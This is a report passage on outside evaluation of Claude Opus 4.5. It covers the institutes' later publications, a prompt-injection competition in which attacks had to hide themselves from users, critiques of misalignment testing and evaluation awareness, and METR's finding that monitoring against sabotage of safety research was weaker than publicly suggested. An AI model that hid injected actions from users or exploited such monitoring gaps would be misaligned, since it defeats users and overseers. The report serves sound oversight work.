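### What the institutes published later

Both institutes have since contributed to publications relevant to these gaps. The earliest known one dates from March 2026, so people reading the card when Anthropic released the model did not have them.

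*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition, hosted by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Staff from CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper. Opus 4.5, with extended thinking off, had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but attackers succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

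The competition's 0.5% and the 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark measure different things. The benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on several models, while the competition counted every failed experiment as an attempt. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack also had to hide itself from the user to count as a success. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes CAISI's role as contributing to the method of analysis. The results concern attacks on a model's user, so they don't show whether the ASL-3 safeguards stop someone seeking help with a weapon.

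UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, includes Opus 4.5 as a comparison in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.5 appears on the chart, but the text gives averages only for two later models, 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a better idea of Opus 4.5's cyber capability. In the same simulation, Opus 4.5 got as far as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which UK AISI describes as stalling after step 11, so Opus 4.5 probably reached about that point on average. On 70 shorter tasks, it performed about as well as another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download both models and remove their safeguards, so by mid-2026 roughly this level of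 cyber capability was available without Anthropic's protections.

These are useful comparisons, but the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI doesn't say in either post whether it tested Opus 4.5 before or after the model's release, so the posts can't show what it told Anthropic in November 2025.

Neither institute is known to have published results on Opus 4.5's biological capabilities or its ASL-3 safeguards. In UK AISI's index of blog posts up to 26 October 2026, only the post on misalignment names the model in its summary. CAISI has published figures for later Claude models as reference points in its reports on Chinese models. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives Opus 4.6 a score of 46% on a set of difficult cyber challenges. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares how often models answer sensitive biology questions,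 with and without publicly known jailbreaks, but keeps the questions private.

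## How did outsiders judge the arrangement?

Outside readers mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.5 but complained about the evidence behind them. Some complaints were about the outside testing and others about Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic could have improved its own tests without asking anyone, but it may have needed the institutes' permission to publish more of their findings.

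### Missing results from outside testers

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.5* went through the system card section by section. He compared it with Google's much shorter document for Gemini 3 Pro and complained that Google described tests it had learned a lot from but didn't share the results. He thought Anthropic's 150-page card was far better but found that Anthropic also withheld results in several places.

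Mowshowitz summed up the entry on CAISI's biology testing as "No data" and added that the result "could be anything". This is nearly right, since CAISI's view, if it appears at all, is an unidentifiable part of Anthropic's one sentence on outside red-teaming. He was more relaxed about nuclear risk. He wanted to see the guidance NNSA gave Anthropic, but was willing to assume it was less alarming than the biology results.

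He also complained that third-party cyber assessments were "fully withheld". Readers indeed couldn't see them, but it's less clear who withheld them. The institutes could have published their findings themselves, as they did in 2024, and they may have asked Anthropic to leave them out.

Mowshowitz gave UK AISI's misalignment testing only two sentences, but he also raised a doubt about Petri, the tool that UK AISI adapted. Gemini 3 Pro scored well on Petri for low evaluation awareness, yet in his experience the model is plainly preoccupied with being tested, and he wondered what this meant for Petri. UK AISI's manual review of flagged transcripts could correct the grader's false alarms but not find sabotage that the grader had missed.

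### Objections to Anthropic's own tests

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Opus 4.5 was "safe enough" but disliked what he called a "shift from benchmarks to vibes". He wrote that benchmarks no longer confidently ruled out risk and that the final decision relied heavily on experts. He also cited Anthropic's admission of doubt about CBRN-4.

His complaint applies at least as well to AI R&D-4. The model scored 0.604 on one of Anthropic's internal research suites, just over the rule-out line of 0.6. Anthropic then relied on an employee survey, in which nine of the 18 respondents said the model had at least doubled their productivity and two described it, with significant caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz found the survey persuasive because the respondents were unanimous about the threshold, but he wanted Anthropic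 to declare in advance that it would use a survey to decide the matter.

Anthropic also set a low bar for the survey. It required only that a majority of respondents believe the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and that a majority put the productivity gain below threefold. The model would still have passed if a quarter of them had thought it could do the job, even though that would have been strong evidence of a real chance that it could. Outsiders could not have answered the survey, but they could have checked the questions and talked to the respondents.

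Mowshowitz objected more broadly to how Anthropic makes these decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide that a model hasn't reached the threshold even when it passes a test designed to show that it has a dangerous capability. He wanted more points at which someone could veto a release.

Both sets of complaints apply to biology. Anthropic ran the uplift trial itself, and the card includes no outside judgment of what the near miss meant for CBRN-4. A third party could have reviewed the trial and given its own estimate of the risk without running new tests.

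### The case for the arrangement

UK AISI chose its own misalignment tests, read the model's full reasoning, and later published a detailed account that included awkward findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, warned in October 2026 that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. UK AISI's imitation of Claude Code helps with this problem.

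These strengths all concern the misalignment testing. There is no public evidence that CAISI had the same freedom or access in its biology testing. UK AISI's full account also came five months after the release, when Anthropic had already released a successor. It therefore couldn't help anyone deciding at launch whether to trust Opus 4.5.

Secrecy is easier to justify for biology, but an outside reviewer can publish a verdict without revealing the details. SecureBio did this in July 2026 when it reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

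SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by helping someone make known weapons was very small but not negligible. It also agreed that the risk from new kinds of weapon was low, though with considerable uncertainty. SecureBio was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to block or redact its review. Still, the review gave readers an outside opinion on the overall biological risk, and the Opus 4.5 card does not include one.

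### Comparison with earlier Anthropic models

The institutes' joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from November 2024, sets a high standard for comparison. It included the institutes' own results in every area they tested, including software and AI development, the area closest to the AI R&D-4 threshold. A year later, Anthropic's own benchmarks could no longer settle whether a model had reached that threshold, and the Opus 4.5 card had no outside results on the question.

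The newer arrangement was better in one respect, because UK AISI's work on Opus 4.5 covered misalignment in some depth and the 2024 tests did not cover it. Neither arrangement gave the public much information at launch, because the joint report came out after the release.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card had sections on alignment testing by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, which specialises in models that covertly work against their developers. A second team would have been especially useful for Opus 4.5, because UK AISI depended on Anthropic's own tool and evaluator model.

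### What the rules required

Two sets of rules dealt with outside evaluation, but neither would have forced Anthropic to publish the missing results at launch.

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic signed it in 2025, and the Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August that year, so the code applied to Opus 4.5. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches early but can't find a suitable evaluator.

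The code names four main risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The subjects Anthropic lists for the two institutes roughly match the first three but don't include manipulation, though one of the exceptions might have applied. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish at most a summary. The European Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on these models until August 2026.

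California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five weeks after Opus 4.5's release. It requires large developers to state how far third parties were involved in assessing a new model for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to involve any. The Opus 4.5 card would probably have met the disclosure requirement, since Anthropic names the institutes and the subjects they covered.

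### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic had tried a deeper form of outside review. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read drafts with and without redactions, asked for further unpublished evidence, and judged the redactions justified on balance. The exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review. No one has described a similar exchange over the Opus 4.5 card.

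Anthropic extended this approach in 2026. METR (2026) read the unredacted sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR (2026) then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic's argument there covered Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model, presumably including Opus 4.5, so that question did receive some outside scrutiny about five months after Opus 4.5's release. According to an updated version of the review, METR (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

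More outside testing would not necessarily have solved the problem of benchmarks that had become too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this conclusion partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. An outside tester of Opus 4.5 might well have made a similar judgment call.

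Access to unpublished material made a bigger difference in METR's review of 20 October 2026, which covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of 15 July, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

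The private version of the August report included examples of worrying past behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged two routes to sabotaging safety research to be riskier, and the monitoring to be weaker, than the public version suggested. UK AISI used simulated scenarios and is not known to have seen records of how Opus 4.5 behaved in real work at Anthropic.

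Anthropic had the right to block or redact the October review but did neither. Two weeks later, it used its redaction rights heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers of the Opus 4.5 card have no such list for CAISI's work.

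METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026, Apollo Research was arguing that the older kind of external testing, which covered only the final version of a model shortly before release, was inadequate. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses the model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

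UK AISI tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5, so its testing was not limited to the final version. But the testing began only 11 days before the release, and the employee survey shows that Anthropic's staff were using the model in their work before the company decided to release it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". 春夏冬 reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, and encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. It decides what those at the lowest level need for a narrow investigation and must approve what they publish, while those at the upper two can publish without approval. METR's team is at the highest level, and all other evaluators have less access and weaker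 publication rights.

UK AISI's access to information in its work on Opus 4.5 looks closest to the lowest level. It is unclear whether Anthropic had to approve what the institute published.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid review of OpenAI's alignment tests. The table compares three of the new agreements with UK AISI's testing in 2025.

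| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Opus 4.5 | One pre-release snapshot for 8 days, including its full reasoning | Summary in Anthropic's card; UK AISI's own report five months later |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for a few categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
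| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

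OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

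Even the restricted agreements provide for disclosures that the Opus 4.5 card lacks. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. With the same right to report, CAISI could at least have told readers what it had been unable to test or publish.

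### Independence and authority

More access doesn't give an evaluator any power over the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

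The two government institutes are probably more independent, although the British government has its own wider agreement with Anthropic. But they have no more authority, since Anthropic can withhold a model from them before release, as it reportedly did to UK AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1.

In February 2026, Wildeford called for independent evaluators with real authority. Anthropic has since accepted part of this argument. Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy framework that governments require developers to engage external evaluators and disclose results. Such a law would make it harder for a company to shut evaluators out. But the framework's summary of developers' obligations does not mention letting evaluators stop a release, which the kind of veto Mowshowitz wanted would require.
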